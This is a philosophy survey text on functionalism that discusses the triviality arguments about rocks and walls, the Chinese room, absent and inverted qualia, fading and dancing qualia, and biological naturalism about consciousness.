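If A stands for "the rock is at 10 or 12 degrees" and B for "the rock is at 11 or 13 degrees", the rock goes from A to B to A to B over the four minutes, which follows the machine's table. The same four minutes also match a machine that cycles through A, B and C, if A is "10 or 13 degrees", B is "11 degrees" and C is "12 degrees". With enough distinct physical states, anyone can construct a matching list for any run of any such machine.

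Temperature is a poor choice for a long run, because the rock cools at night and its temperatures repeat. Putnam used the rock's complete physical state instead. He argued that no ordinary object is ever in exactly the same complete state twice, because the radiation and gravity reaching it from its surroundings never exactly repeat, so there are always new states to put on the lists. If running the right automaton is enough for a mind, and automata of this simple kind are the right ones, then the rock has a mind.

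Searle (1990) made a similar claim about a wall in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*. Some pattern among the movements of the wall's molecules has the same structure as the word-processing program Wordstar, so under that description the wall is running Wordstar. A big enough wall would also run whatever program the brain runs.

Putnam argued that anything with the right outputs for its inputs realises every automaton with that input-output pattern. He did not claim that a rock realises all such automata, because a rock lacks the right outputs. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) illustrates his argument with two machines. One outputs 0 for every number. The other does a long calculation to check whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. If Putnam is right, the first machine also counts as testing for primes. Inner workings would then make no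 difference, and functionalism would collapse into the behaviourism it was meant to improve on.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replies that a machine table describes what a system *would* do, as well as what it actually does. If a cloud had covered the sun at 9:01, the rock might have stayed at 11 degrees, so being in B does not reliably lead it into A. A table may also list states that never occur during a particular run, and Putnam's lists contain nothing that corresponds to them. Block's bucket of water failed to realise a table for the same reason.

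Chalmers then weakens his own objection by showing that an object needs only a clock and a dial to meet it. The clock is a part that goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and the dial is a part that stays where someone sets it. With the dial at 1, we label the clock's successive states with the machine's states on its actual run. With the dial at 2, we label them with a run that starts from a machine state not yet used, and so on until every machine state has been used. The object would then go into the correct next state from any state in the table. Many ordinary objects contain something like a clock, and marks on a rock could serve as a dial.

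Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. They can only follow a fixed sequence of states, whereas a person would have acted differently if events had gone differently. Requiring inputs helps to exclude the rock, because its clock runs the same way whatever anyone does to it. But an object could still meet this requirement if it kept a record of every input. Each history of inputs leaves a different record, so we can label each record with the state that the prime-testing machine would have reached after the same history. The machine that always answers 0 would then count as a prime-tester if it had a dial and such a record. Similarly, two people who would always behave alike would realise the same automaton if they carried dials and video cameras.

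Chalmers's solution requires the object's parts to match the machine's parts. In the automata discussed so far, the whole machine is in a single state at a time, with no internal structure. Chalmers replaces this state with a list of values, one for each component, as in a computer's memory. A rule gives each component's next value, which may depend on the values of the others and on the input. To implement the machine, a physical system must have a separate region for each component, and the rules must hold for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur.

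A fake could meet this condition only if every part stored a record of the previous states of all the parts. With three parts, the records would triple in length at each step, reaching about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length after 100 steps. No rock or wall stores such records, whereas the brain has billions of parts that really do affect one another.

This reply also fits later forms of functionalism better than Putnam's original version. A Ramsey sentence for pain already requires several distinct states that cause one another, and causal relations support claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. The triviality argument is strongest against the idea that a person is in a single machine-table state, which most functionalists had given up for other reasons.

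### What remains in dispute

Chalmers admits that the condition on parts is imperfect. It lets in impossibly large fakes, which seem to have the wrong causal structure. It may also be too strict, because many real computers use virtual memory, which moves data between physical locations while a program runs. Chalmers suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each kind of transition, but leaves the details open.

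Anderson and Piccinini's 2024 proposal rules out the rock in a different way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, knowing a physical state should give us no more information about the course of a computation than knowing the computational state it stands for. Someone who knows only that the machine is in A cannot tell how far the run has gone, but someone who knows that the rock is at 12 degrees can tell that this is its second time in A. The temperature carries information that the machine's state lacks, so by this test the rock does not perform the computation. *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism?*, a commentary on the proposal, questions the need for any general test. It argues that an object may fit many computational descriptions, as a pile of cards can be one pack or fifty-two cards, and that scientists need only choose the descriptions that serve their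 purposes. That may be enough for scientists, but it is less help to computational functionalists, who need a fact about which computation a brain performs that does not depend on anyone's purposes.

Searle concedes that a better account of computation would probably stop his wall from counting as running Wordstar, but he thinks a deeper problem would remain under any definition. He argues that a carburettor must produce a physical effect, so it can't be made of just any material, whereas the 0s and 1s in a computer are there only because someone treats certain voltages as 0s and 1s. Computation would then depend on an observer, and it could not explain how a brain works.

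He is right about the labels. A circuit that outputs 7 volts when both inputs are 7 volts, and 4 volts otherwise, computes "and" if 7 volts means 1 and "or" if 7 volts means 0. But the pattern of causes is the same under either reading, and the circuit has that pattern whether or not anyone interprets it. Functionalists can define mental states by the pattern. Chalmers similarly grants that a system realises many automata and that observers choose which one to talk about, but denies that they choose which ones it realises.

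Others doubt that what a system would have done can matter so much. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system goes through the sequence of states that an automaton goes through on one particular run. That is enough to cause trouble for functionalism if only what actually happens in a brain bears on its owner's experience. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Suppose that someone blocks a connection in an idle part of the system, where it would have mattered only if the input had been different. It is hard to believe that this could end a conscious experience. Functionalists have to say that it might, if it changes the system's organisation enough, because their definitions concern typical causes and effects, not only actual ones. The puzzle challenges functionalism about experience,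 where the idea of a role already faces the most difficulty, but it doesn't show that functional definitions fit rocks.

### The Chinese room

The rock and the wall raise the question of whether an object runs a program at all. In an earlier paper, *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) assumed that something runs the program and asked whether it thereby understands anything. He was discussing programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A reader will infer that he didn't eat it. Schank's programs could give such answers too, using stored information about restaurants. Searle used the name *strong AI* for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands the story, and that the program explains how people understand it.

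Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He follows the rules to decide which symbols to hand out in response to which others, recognising them only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he returns answers. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He has everything a computer running the same program would have, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

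According to the *systems reply*, given by defenders of strong AI at Berkeley, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the working in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. A defender may say that he now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He argues that insisting the Chinese subsystem must understand because it gives the right answers assumes what is in dispute. By that standard, his stomach might count as understanding something, since it also takes in inputs,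 processes them and produces outputs.

The step from "I do not understand" to "nothing in me understands" is weak. A part of a person can have a property that the whole person lacks, such as a kidney's weight of about 150 grams. Chalmers argues that the room contains two causal organisations, Searle's brain and the interacting marks on paper, just as one computer can run two independent programs, and that we should expect two minds. A defender of the systems reply would therefore predict Searle's ignorance of Chinese. But the reply does not show that the second mind exists, and the example leaves the matter open unless we have an independent reason to think that computation suffices for understanding.

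The *robot reply*, which Searle heard at Yale, puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera and working limbs, so that its symbols have causal links to hamburgers as well as to one another. Searle first responds that this gives up strong AI, because it requires more than a program. He then argues that the camera and limbs add no understanding. If he were inside the robot in the computer's place, some of the symbols he received would come from the camera and some that he sent out would move the legs, but he would not know either of these things and would still only be manipulating symbols by their shapes.

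That second response depends on his answer to the systems reply. Defenders of the robot reply don't claim that the man inside understands, and the robot's understanding may depend on links that the man knows nothing about. Memorising the rules no longer puts the whole system in the man's head, because the system now includes a camera, limbs and their connections with the things around them.

A related reply appeals to a program that simulates every firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle responds by imagining a man who imitates the brain's synapses by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes. Searle thinks neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy the form of the brain's activity but not its power to produce understanding. This case matters for anyone who, like Churchland, thinks the important organisation is at the level of neurons. But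 it relies on the same intuition about a complicated whole, and that intuition is least secure when the whole is a detailed copy of a brain.

### Functionalism without the program

Even if the Chinese room argument succeeds, it shows only that running a program is not sufficient for understanding, and many functionalists never said that it was. Lewis's definitions mention injuries and bodily movements, not programs. A long-arm functionalist can say that a belief about hamburgers must have the right causal connections with hamburgers, which the symbols in the room lack. A psychofunctionalist can require a particular kind of inner processing. None of these theories implies that a man with a rule book understands Chinese.

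Searle allowed that something without a human brain might have a mind. In his version of the *many mansions reply*, an opponent says that whatever causal processes understanding requires, engineers may one day build machines that have them. His only objection was that this abandons the precise claim that mental processes are computations on symbols. He also thought it an open empirical question whether Martians with brains made of different stuff might understand, just as it is whether something other than chlorophyll could support photosynthesis. In a later exchange in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that aeroplanes don't need feathers to fly, but they must share a bird's power to overcome gravity.

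Searle accepts that different materials might produce the same mental states, but he disagrees with functionalists about which powers this requires. Functionalists count only the powers that relate a state to inputs, outputs and other states. Searle thinks a brain also has the power to produce understanding, and that something could have those relations without that power. The Chinese room supports his view only if we already agree that a system could have all these relations, rather than just run the program, and still not understand.

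### Could two people have the same pain?

Because functionalists define mental states together, a difference in one state can spread to the others. Block uses a toy theory in which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Suppose that this is true of Ann. Ben is exactly like her, except that worry makes him bite his nails instead. On Ann's theory, a person is in pain if and only if:

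∃x ∃y (skin damage causes x & x causes "ouch" and y & y causes brow wrinkling & the person is in x)

Nothing in Ben causes his brow to wrinkle, so none of his states can replace y. The definition therefore implies that he isn't in pain when he burns his hand, although the burn hurts him and makes him cry out just as it does Ann.

The problem of *holism* arises because a realistic functional theory links pain to beliefs and beliefs to one another. People differ somewhere in how they reason or what they want, so if every link helps define a state, no two people share any mental state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, animals without our elaborate beliefs could not share our pains, and people who cannot feel pain might share few or none of our beliefs. This is an extreme form of chauvinism, in which a definition that fits one person's mental states excludes everyone else's.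 Block and Fodor had earlier raised a version of the problem against machine tables.

One repair is to accept an approximate match. Lewis asked only that most of the platitudes about the mind hold, and in a full theory Ben would satisfy nearly all of them. But it is hard to say how close the match must be. We can't decide by counting the clauses that hold, because we can write the same theory with many short clauses or a few long ones, and some clauses matter more than others. If we relax the standard too far, the definition will also fit Block's toy with its artificial skin and its recording of "ouch".

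Another repair, which Sydney Shoemaker also suggested, is to define each state by only the part of the theory that matters to it. The definition of pain might include injury, dislike and the effort to get away, but leave out how worry affects someone's face. Ann and Ben then share pain even though their worries differ. But this requires deciding which links belong to the definition and which merely happen to hold. That decision is hardest for analytic functionalists, because they need to separate what is true of pain by the meaning of the word from what people have learned about it. W. V. Quine gave influential arguments against drawing any such line. Psychofunctionalists can treat the decision as a scientific question and keep the links that let psychologists predict how people in general will behave.

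A functionalist could also let mental states be more or less alike, instead of requiring two people to be in exactly the same state. Ann's pain and Ben's would then be very similar, a dog's somewhat less so and an octopus's perhaps much less. Psychological laws would hold only roughly across these cases, but Fodor had already accepted that such laws have exceptions. But the question "is the octopus in pain?" might then have no yes-or-no answer, and that is harder to accept for a feeling than for a belief about the weather.

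## Could a functional duplicate of a person feel nothing?

A functional duplicate of a person is a system with the same functional organisation as that person, whatever it is made of. Block thought such a system might have no *qualia*, the felt qualities of experience, such as how pain feels or how red looks. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's words, there might be nothing "it is like" to be that system. If so, functionalism leaves out what people care about most when they ask whether something is in pain.

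### The nation of China

Block begins by imagining a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head. Signals from the sense organs switch on lights inside the head, and buttons there control the nerves that move the muscles. A crowd of little men watches the lights. Each man is responsible for one square of a machine table that describes you. A card on the wall shows the current state. One man's only job is to press button 191 and change the card to M when the card shows G and light 17 comes on. None of the men needs much intelligence, yet the body behaves just as you would.

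In the larger version, the government of China agrees to realise a human mind for an hour. Each of a billion citizens takes over the job of one little man and receives a two-way radio, which connects them to one another and to the artificial body. Satellites display the current state so that everyone can see it. If you have a headache, this system is in the state that functionalists identify with having one. Block doubts that it feels anything, and calls the reasoning that follows the *absent qualia argument*:

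1. If a feeling is identical to a functional state, anything in that state has the feeling.
2. The population of China could be in that state.
3. There is reason to doubt that it would have the feeling.
4. So there is reason to doubt that the feeling is identical to the functional state.

Block answers several objections to the second step. One is that a flood on the Yangtze would disrupt the system but not you. Block replies that only nerve signals in the artificial body count as the system's inputs, just as a bomb inside a computer is not one of the computer's inputs. Another objection is that the system might be too slow to hold a conversation. Block replies that we could meet intelligent creatures who seemed motionless until we sped up a film of them, and who had to slow down films of us.

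The number of people is a bigger difficulty. According to Sayan's *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (1987), Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that the system would need at least 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ people, and that nobody can have a reliable intuition about a crowd of that size. A defender of Block can reduce the number to about 10¹¹, a hundred times Block's billion, by having each person imitate one neuron. This version also fits later functionalism better, since most later functionalists gave up machine tables.

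Putnam had tried to exclude such cases by requiring that no part of a creature in pain itself have the right kind of table. Block replies by imagining tiny people who build spaceships the size of electrons and protons and fly them so as to imitate ordinary matter. You eat food and breathe air made of these ships, and after a few years your body consists of them. Your neurons work as they always did, so presumably you can still feel pain, even though your parts contain minds. Block concludes that the minds inside the Chinese system are not why we doubt that it has feelings. He suggests that we doubt it because the system's psychology and physiology are so unlike ours.

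### Is the doubt only a prejudice?

Block concedes that a lump of grey tissue seems no more plausible as a source of feeling than a crowd of little men. But we know that we have both brains and feelings, so we know that brains can produce feelings, and we have no such knowledge about nations. Pain is usually the best explanation when another person screams, whereas the best explanation of the Chinese system's scream is that its designers built it to imitate you.

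This second reason makes the system's screams poor evidence of pain but doesn't show that it feels none. It also wouldn't apply to a duplicate that nobody had designed. Block's case therefore rests on a more general principle, that we should reject a theory with an absurd consequence unless we have independent reason to believe the theory or can explain the absurdity away. His case then depends largely on how good the other arguments for functionalism are, and he thought them poor.

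The textbook chapter *Four Challenges to Functionalism* concludes that almost any kind of functionalism is false if the intuition is right. Block's verdict depends on the version. He thinks analytic functionalism is the most vulnerable to the objection because its definitions are so coarse. Psychofunctionalists can require the system to match your unconscious processes too. Every true psychological theory about you would then be true of the system, and Block accepts this as a good reason to say that it has beliefs and memories. He still doubts that it has feelings, because he doubts that psychologists' theories explain them. An experimenter who measured how loud various sounds seemed to the system would get the same results whether or not it felt anything.

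Realiser functionalists can't easily answer the objection by pointing to the difference in material, because a nation organised in this way would still have a state that plays the pain role.

### How do you know that you are in pain?

If you have a headache, you believe that you have one. Your duplicate would be in the corresponding state, so if it has beliefs at all, it presumably believes that it has a headache too. Sydney Shoemaker used this to argue that a duplicate without feelings is impossible. The argument of Shoemaker (1975), in *Functionalism and Qualia*, which was a reply to Block and Fodor's paper of 1972, runs roughly as follows:

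1. Pain tends to make you believe that you are in a state that feels a certain way.
2. Any state that played the same functional role would produce the same belief.
3. So if a state without feeling could play that role, the feeling would make no difference to what pain causes, including your beliefs about it.
4. You cannot know about something that makes no difference to what you believe.
5. You do know how your pains feel.
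6. So no state without feeling could play that role.

A brain scan would not settle whether a functional duplicate feels pain. Suppose a scan shows that someone who seems to be in pain lacks the brain state that the rest of us are in when we think we are in pain. This would count against their feeling pain only if the rest of us really do feel it, and our evidence for that is our behaviour and introspection. If that evidence is enough to show that we feel pain, it is also enough to show that they do.

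The fourth step of Shoemaker's argument relies on a causal theory of knowledge, on which nobody can know about a feature of a mental state unless that feature affects something. He was not arguing that a claim is meaningless if nobody can check it. The argument concerns only duplicates that feel nothing. Shoemaker allowed that two functional duplicates might feel different things, as when one person's experience of red is like another's experience of green.

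Block (1980), in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, accepted the causal theory of knowledge but rejected the third step. Let "ersatz pain" be a state that plays pain's role without feeling like anything. Even if some system could have ersatz pain, it doesn't follow that the feeling of *your* pain makes no difference to its effects. A hydraulic computer works by moving fluid, and an electrical computer could have functionally identical states without any fluid, but it doesn't follow that the hydraulic computer could work without its fluid. In the same way, the feeling of your pain may be what makes you believe you are in pain, while something else produces that belief in the duplicate. Block says that someone who believes in ersatz pain doesn't have to think of qualia as Shoemaker's opponent seems to, as resembling the colour of the wires in a sealed computer, which has no effect on how the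 computer works.

Block traces the mistake to an ambiguity between two claims:

- Your pain could lose its feeling and still have all the same effects.
- Some other state could have all the effects of your pain and no feeling.

If the first claim were true, we could not know how our pains feel. But Block needs only the second claim to refute functionalism, and the second does not imply the first. Functionalists may overlook the difference because they think that whatever plays the pain role is pain, so for them there is no "other state". But they can't assume this, because it is the view in dispute.

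Block's answer explains how you can know you are in pain, but it doesn't let you prove you are not the duplicate, who is just as confident. A causal theory of knowledge doesn't require such a proof. You can know by sight that there is a tree in front of you, even though someone with a perfect hallucination would be equally sure. Those who think knowledge requires ruling out such alternatives will still be worried. In a 1981 reply, *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, Shoemaker agreed with Block that functionalism fails as a general theory of mind if a state without feeling can be functionally equivalent to pain.

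### Imaginable and possible

Most people can easily imagine that the Chinese system feels nothing, but we can also imagine things that could not exist, such as a hot gas whose molecules are barely moving. As Joseph Levine explains in *Materialism and Qualia*, the philosopher Saul Kripke thought that someone who seems to imagine such a gas is really imagining something else that affects our senses as heat does. Kripke denied that we could explain away the apparent possibility of pain without C-fibres this way, because anything that feels like pain is pain.

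Functionalists need not worry about that example, since they already accept that pain can occur without C-fibres. But Levine points out in *On Leaving Out What It's Like* that they face a similar problem, since we can seemingly imagine creatures that match us functionally but have no qualia. Functionalists could reply that nobody has imagined such a creature in enough detail. When we picture a crowd with radios, we notice no sign of feeling, but we wouldn't notice one by picturing billions of neurons either. This reply makes the intuition weak evidence that a duplicate could lack feeling, but it does not explain why the right organisation would have to produce feeling, which functionalists also need to do.

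Suppose that a functional duplicate of a person who feels nothing is possible in the widest sense, even if the laws of nature rule it out. Then feeling pain cannot be the same thing as being in a functional state, which would refute both role functionalism about feelings and analytic functionalism. However, it might still be a law of nature that every functional duplicate of a conscious person is conscious. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) compares the case with relativity. We can make sense of a world where Einstein's theory is false, but that is no evidence against the theory in our world.

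Chalmers grants that a duplicate without feeling is conceivable but argues that our laws of nature do not allow one. He defends the *principle of organisational invariance*, which is that any two systems with the same functional organisation, described in enough detail to settle everything they would do, have exactly the same kinds of experience.

### Fading qualia

Chalmers uses Pylyshyn's thought experiment, in which engineers replace a person's neurons with chips one at a time. He assumes that a silicon duplicate of you, called Robot, feels nothing, and aims to refute that assumption.

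1. Engineers replace one of your neurons with a chip that does the same job. Tiny converters turn the chemical and electrical signals reaching it into digital ones, and turn its output back again.
2. They replace the neuron next to it and connect the two chips directly. They go on like this until you have no neurons left and are just like Robot. Your functional organisation and your behaviour stay the same throughout.
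3. You began with vivid experiences and Robot has none, so your experiences must either disappear suddenly at some step or fade away over many steps.
4. If they disappeared suddenly, replacing one neuron would remove all the experience you had left. The engineers could turn your experience on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, since no known fundamental law of nature has such a sudden break in it.
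5. If they faded, someone partway through, called Joe, would have only faint experiences. Suppose that you are watching a basketball game with a throbbing headache. Where you see bright red and yellow uniforms and hear a roaring crowd, Joe sees a dull pink and hears a distant rumble, and his head barely hurts. But Joe has the same organisation as you, so he says that the colours are brilliant, the noise is deafening and his head is splitting.
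6. Joe is rational and attentive, and he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this very implausible too. So your experiences would neither fade nor vanish, and Robot has them as well.

The argument depends most on the premise that a rational being who is paying attention, and whose mind is not malfunctioning, cannot be massively wrong about its own experience. Chalmers presents this as a generalisation from the cases we know, not as a truth of logic. Some people who have gone blind insist that they can see, but Chalmers says that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not.

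Searle had imagined a more frightening outcome, in which you realise that you are going blind, try to cry out, and hear your own voice calmly say that it sees a red object. Chalmers replies that your brain could not form this new belief, because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did, and Searle would hardly say that the chips produced the horror.

The argument also applies to the China brain. The engineers could use people with radios instead of chips to replace the neurons, until a population controlled the body. These people could then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records, until only one man was left, much like Searle in the Chinese room. Chalmers concludes that both the population and the one-man system would have your experiences, though the man himself would not.

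### Dancing qualia

Robot might have experiences that differ from yours, such as seeing blue where you see red. The fading argument can't rule this out, because someone halfway between you and Robot might see purple and still judge correctly how bright it was and how it differed from other colours. Chalmers addresses this case with a separate argument.

Chalmers imagines your brain being replaced with silicon a tenth at a time, on the assumption that the silicon version would see blue where you see red. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to take you from one to the other, so at least two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably. Suppose you are at one of these stages and someone called Bill is at the next. Engineers copy the circuit that distinguishes Bill's brain from yours and install the copy in your head with a switch. When they flip the switch, the new circuit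 takes over and you become like Bill, so the red apple on your desk looks blue to you. If they flip it repeatedly, the colour alternates. But your functional organisation hasn't changed, so you don't say "that's odd" or even pause. Chalmers thinks it extremely implausible that you could be looking straight at the apple and not notice.

Chalmers considers what would happen if someone did the experiment. The subject would report that nothing had changed, and he says that this evidence would be hard to dispute. But the report would not be evidence, because people who believe in dancing qualia expect the same report.

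Chalmers admits that the argument does not rule out differences too slight to notice, or differences that depend on how fast the system runs. He also admits that it fails if the engineers replace half the brain at once, because the result might be a new person with no earlier experience to compare. At most, both arguments show that the right organisation always produces the same experience under our laws of nature. They do not show that the experience *is* the organisation, so a dualist could accept the resulting view, which Chalmers calls *nonreductive functionalism*.

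### Could Joe be wrong?

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, sees nothing absurd in failing to notice the switch. If the front of your brain gets exactly the same signals from the back as before, introspection could easily miss a real change in experience. Psychologists have also shown that people can miss large changes in what they are looking at, but this is weaker support because such failures usually depend on where people direct their attention, and Chalmers's subject is attending to the apple.

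According to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), Block objected in 2023 that Joe does malfunction, because his introspection has gone badly wrong. Chalmers says that Joe's mind works as well as yours because it has the same organisation. But that assumes that organisation settles whether introspection is working, which someone who believes in absent qualia will deny. They already disbelieve Robot when it says that it sees bright red, and may ask why Joe's reports deserve more trust when they come from the same organisation. Chalmers can reply that Joe is conscious and Robot is supposed not to be, and that conscious beings are normally right about their own experiences. However, we have checked this only in beings with ordinary brains.

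Mogensen offers a way to resist the argument without saying that Joe is wrong. If someone replaces a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold bit by bit, at some point it becomes unclear whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle there, but the statue never turns into a faint one, or into a statue of somebody else. If consciousness is a pattern of *brain* activity, the same could happen as chips replace neurons. It would become unclear whether Joe had your vivid experience, but he would never clearly have a dull one, so at no stage would he be clearly conscious and mistaken.

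This solution works only if it can be indeterminate whether something is conscious at all, which many philosophers find unintelligible. It also requires that an experience depend on activity across the whole brain. Otherwise, engineers could replace only the neurons for vision, and Joe would then hear the crowd, see nothing and insist that he could see. On Mogensen's view, the parts of an experience occur only as parts of the whole, so Joe could not lose his visual experience alone. People who think that small areas of the brain produce particular experiences on their own will reject this view. Even so, Mogensen shows that Chalmers's two options, sudden loss and gradual fading, are exhaustive only if consciousness has sharp boundaries.

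### Does feeling require a living body?

Chalmers's argument starts with chips that do exactly what neurons do, and some opponents deny that such chips are possible. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth follows Cao in thinking that what neurons do depends heavily on what they are made of. For example, some neurons may fire partly to keep chemicals produced by their own metabolism from building up and damaging them. A chip without that metabolism would have to imitate the firing without needing it.

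Chalmers replied to this kind of objection in 1995. If no chip can do a neuron's job, there are no silicon duplicates, and the principle of organisational invariance is unaffected because it applies only to duplicates. So Seth can be right about chips without showing that a duplicate could lack feeling. The limits of chips would still matter a great deal to anyone hoping to build a conscious computer.

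Seth also defends *biological naturalism*, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. (Searle introduced the name for a somewhat different view.) Seth thinks that the brain constantly guesses the causes of the signals it receives, and that these guesses make up what we experience. Many of the guesses are about the body, and they help keep things such as blood pressure within the limits needed for survival. Seth suggests that this is why emotions feel good or bad. Individual cells also maintain themselves by continually rebuilding their own parts and boundaries, whereas a computer or a car factory makes things other than itself. Seth therefore sees no clear line between the material and the process that matters for consciousness.

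A functionalist can answer that staying alive is something a system does. If feeling depends on regulating a fragile body, a functional definition can include that regulation, and a machine that had to keep itself going might satisfy it. Seth comes close to agreeing when he says that life need not be based on carbon, and that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like living things. His main target is computational functionalism, and he mentions versions of functionalism that do not reduce the mind to computation. To refute functionalism in general, he would have to show that living matter contributes something beyond what it does. His account of emotion explains why human feelings are so closely tied to staying alive, but it doesn't show that nothing else could have feelings. Seth says that his arguments make computational functionalism less plausible but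 don't disprove it.

Seth also points out that nothing gets wet inside a computer that simulates a rainstorm. By the same reasoning, a computer that simulates a brain need not feel anything. But a computer that simulates an adding machine really does add, so the comparison with rain supports Seth only if feeling is unlike adding, which is the point in dispute. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, whom Mogensen quotes, sees no reason why a simulation of the relevant brain architecture would not be conscious. AI researchers lean the same way. According to Schwitzgebel's draft book *AI and Consciousness*, in a 2024 survey of 582 researchers, 70 per cent expected conscious AI by 2100 and 25 per cent expected it within ten years.

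Block's complaint in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025) is more limited than Seth's. He thinks computational functionalists, who assume that only the role matters for consciousness, overlook the possibility that the role's realisers, the biological mechanisms that carry out the computations, matter too. In 1978 he had suggested that qualia might depend on the brain's physiology and not on the flow of information through it.

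The 2025 paper adds that the choice affects animals as well as machines. If computational roles matter, an advanced computer may be a better candidate for consciousness than a simple animal whose nervous system does little computing, but the animal may be the better candidate if biological mechanisms matter. Anyone who prefers the biological answer must say which features of nerve cells are necessary, and a list that is too specific would exclude animals that do feel pain. Block recognised this problem in 1980, when he rejected functional definitions drawn from physiology as too chauvinist. Asking a duplicate wouldn't help to settle the list, because it would say it was in pain whether or not it felt any.

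## Do functional definitions leave out what seeing a colour is like?

Even if every functional duplicate of you must feel something, as Shoemaker argued, it might not feel what you feel. In 1689 John Locke described a case in which a violet produces in one person's mind the appearance that a marigold produces in another's. Both people would call the violet blue and the marigold yellow, and they would never find out about the difference because neither can enter the other's mind.

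Philosophers usually illustrate the *inverted spectrum* with red and green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* calls the two people Nonvert and Invert. Both can tell ripe tomatoes from green ones, and both call fire engines "red". But when Invert looks at a ripe tomato, he has the experience Nonvert has when looking at grass. The name "inverted spectrum" is slightly misleading, because the light and the tomatoes are the same for both people and only their experiences differ.

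A functionalist might define seeing red as the state that ripe tomatoes and similar things typically cause, and that typically leads people to believe and say that something is red. Nonvert and Invert are both in that state, so the definition counts their experiences as the same. Inversion therefore threatens the definition of each particular experience, even if a duplicate without feeling is impossible.

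The objection works only if Invert and Nonvert have the same internal functional organisation, since functionalists never claimed that people who behave alike must be in the same mental state. Block and Fodor, who first used inversion against functionalism in 1972, argued that the story is conceptually coherent. But a coherent story can describe something impossible, such as a hot gas whose molecules barely move. Chalmers's argument from dancing qualia does not establish a functional definition of what seeing red is, because it concerns only our laws of nature, and such a definition would have to hold whatever the laws were.

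### A place among the colours

Functionalists can describe seeing red by its similarities to other colour experiences, as well as by its causes, such as tomatoes. Red looks more like orange than like blue, and people show this when they sort, match and confuse colours. A *quality space* places experiences closer together the more alike they are. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* describes an approach that defines the "redness of red" entirely by its relations to other colour qualities.

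Whether this works depends on the shape of the space. One standard chart puts red, yellow, green and blue at equal distances around a circle. These are the *unique hues*, which have shades that do not look like mixtures. (There is a green that is neither bluish nor yellowish, but every purple looks both bluish and reddish.) Red and green are opposed, since nothing looks reddish-green, and so are blue and yellow. Suppose we try to define the experience of red, x, using only these facts:

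∃y ∃z ∃w (x is opposed to y & z is opposed to w & x blends with z and with w)

Red fits x if y is green, z is yellow and w is blue. But green fits equally well if y is red, and so do yellow and blue with the right substitutions. Turning the circle by 180 degrees swaps every hue with its opposite and preserves all the relations. Adding that tomatoes cause x would not help, because tomatoes cause Invert's experience too.

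If the colour space is asymmetrical, the relations between colours can distinguish each hue from the others. Yellow is the hue that is lightest when it is most vivid, and blue is its opposite. Of red and green, red is the one separated from blue by a wide range of purples. Each of the four hues then has a description that fits no other, and anyone whose experiences were swapped would make different judgements about which colours are alike.

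### Can people's colours be flipped?

The philosopher C. L. Hardin used facts like these to argue against the inverted spectrum. Colours differ in lightness and *saturation* (vividness) as well as hue. If Invert's hues were turned by 180 degrees, Invert would say the most vivid blues are lighter than the most vivid yellows, and everyone else would say the opposite. People can also distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green. Some bluish reds that Nonvert can tell apart would therefore look identical to Invert, and a simple test would reveal this.

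In 1999 the psychologist Stephen Palmer pointed out three other transformations that at least avoid the problem with vivid yellows.

| What is reversed | A possible giveaway |
|---|---|
| Red and green | There are more distinguishable shades on the red side of the circle, because of the purples |
| Blue and yellow, and also black and white | Dark yellow is brown, which looks like a different colour, but dark blue still looks blue |
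| All three pairs | Both of the above |

Someone with the blue–yellow and black–white reversal, for example, would see brown where other people see light blue, and might find light blue and deep blue as different as brown and yellow look to us. Hardin added that red seems warm and blue cool, perhaps for reasons unrelated to fire and ice. Nobody has described a reversal of normal human colour vision that would clearly escape detection.

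Block and Shoemaker thought the asymmetry of human colour space hardly mattered. Functionalists claim to define colour experience in every creature that could have it, so a single possible creature with a symmetrical quality space would refute them. Shoemaker suggested someone who sees only in black, white and grey, whose experiences could be reversed like a photographic negative. Block suggested people much like us who find a separate name for light green as natural as we find "pink" for light red.

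This is a good reply, though it moves the argument from humans to creatures whose experiences we can describe only sketchily. Some philosophers deny that there could be such creatures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon argue that every possible quality space must be asymmetrical. Harrison (1999) goes further in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, arguing that nobody can coherently specify two different sets of experiences that stand in all the same relations.

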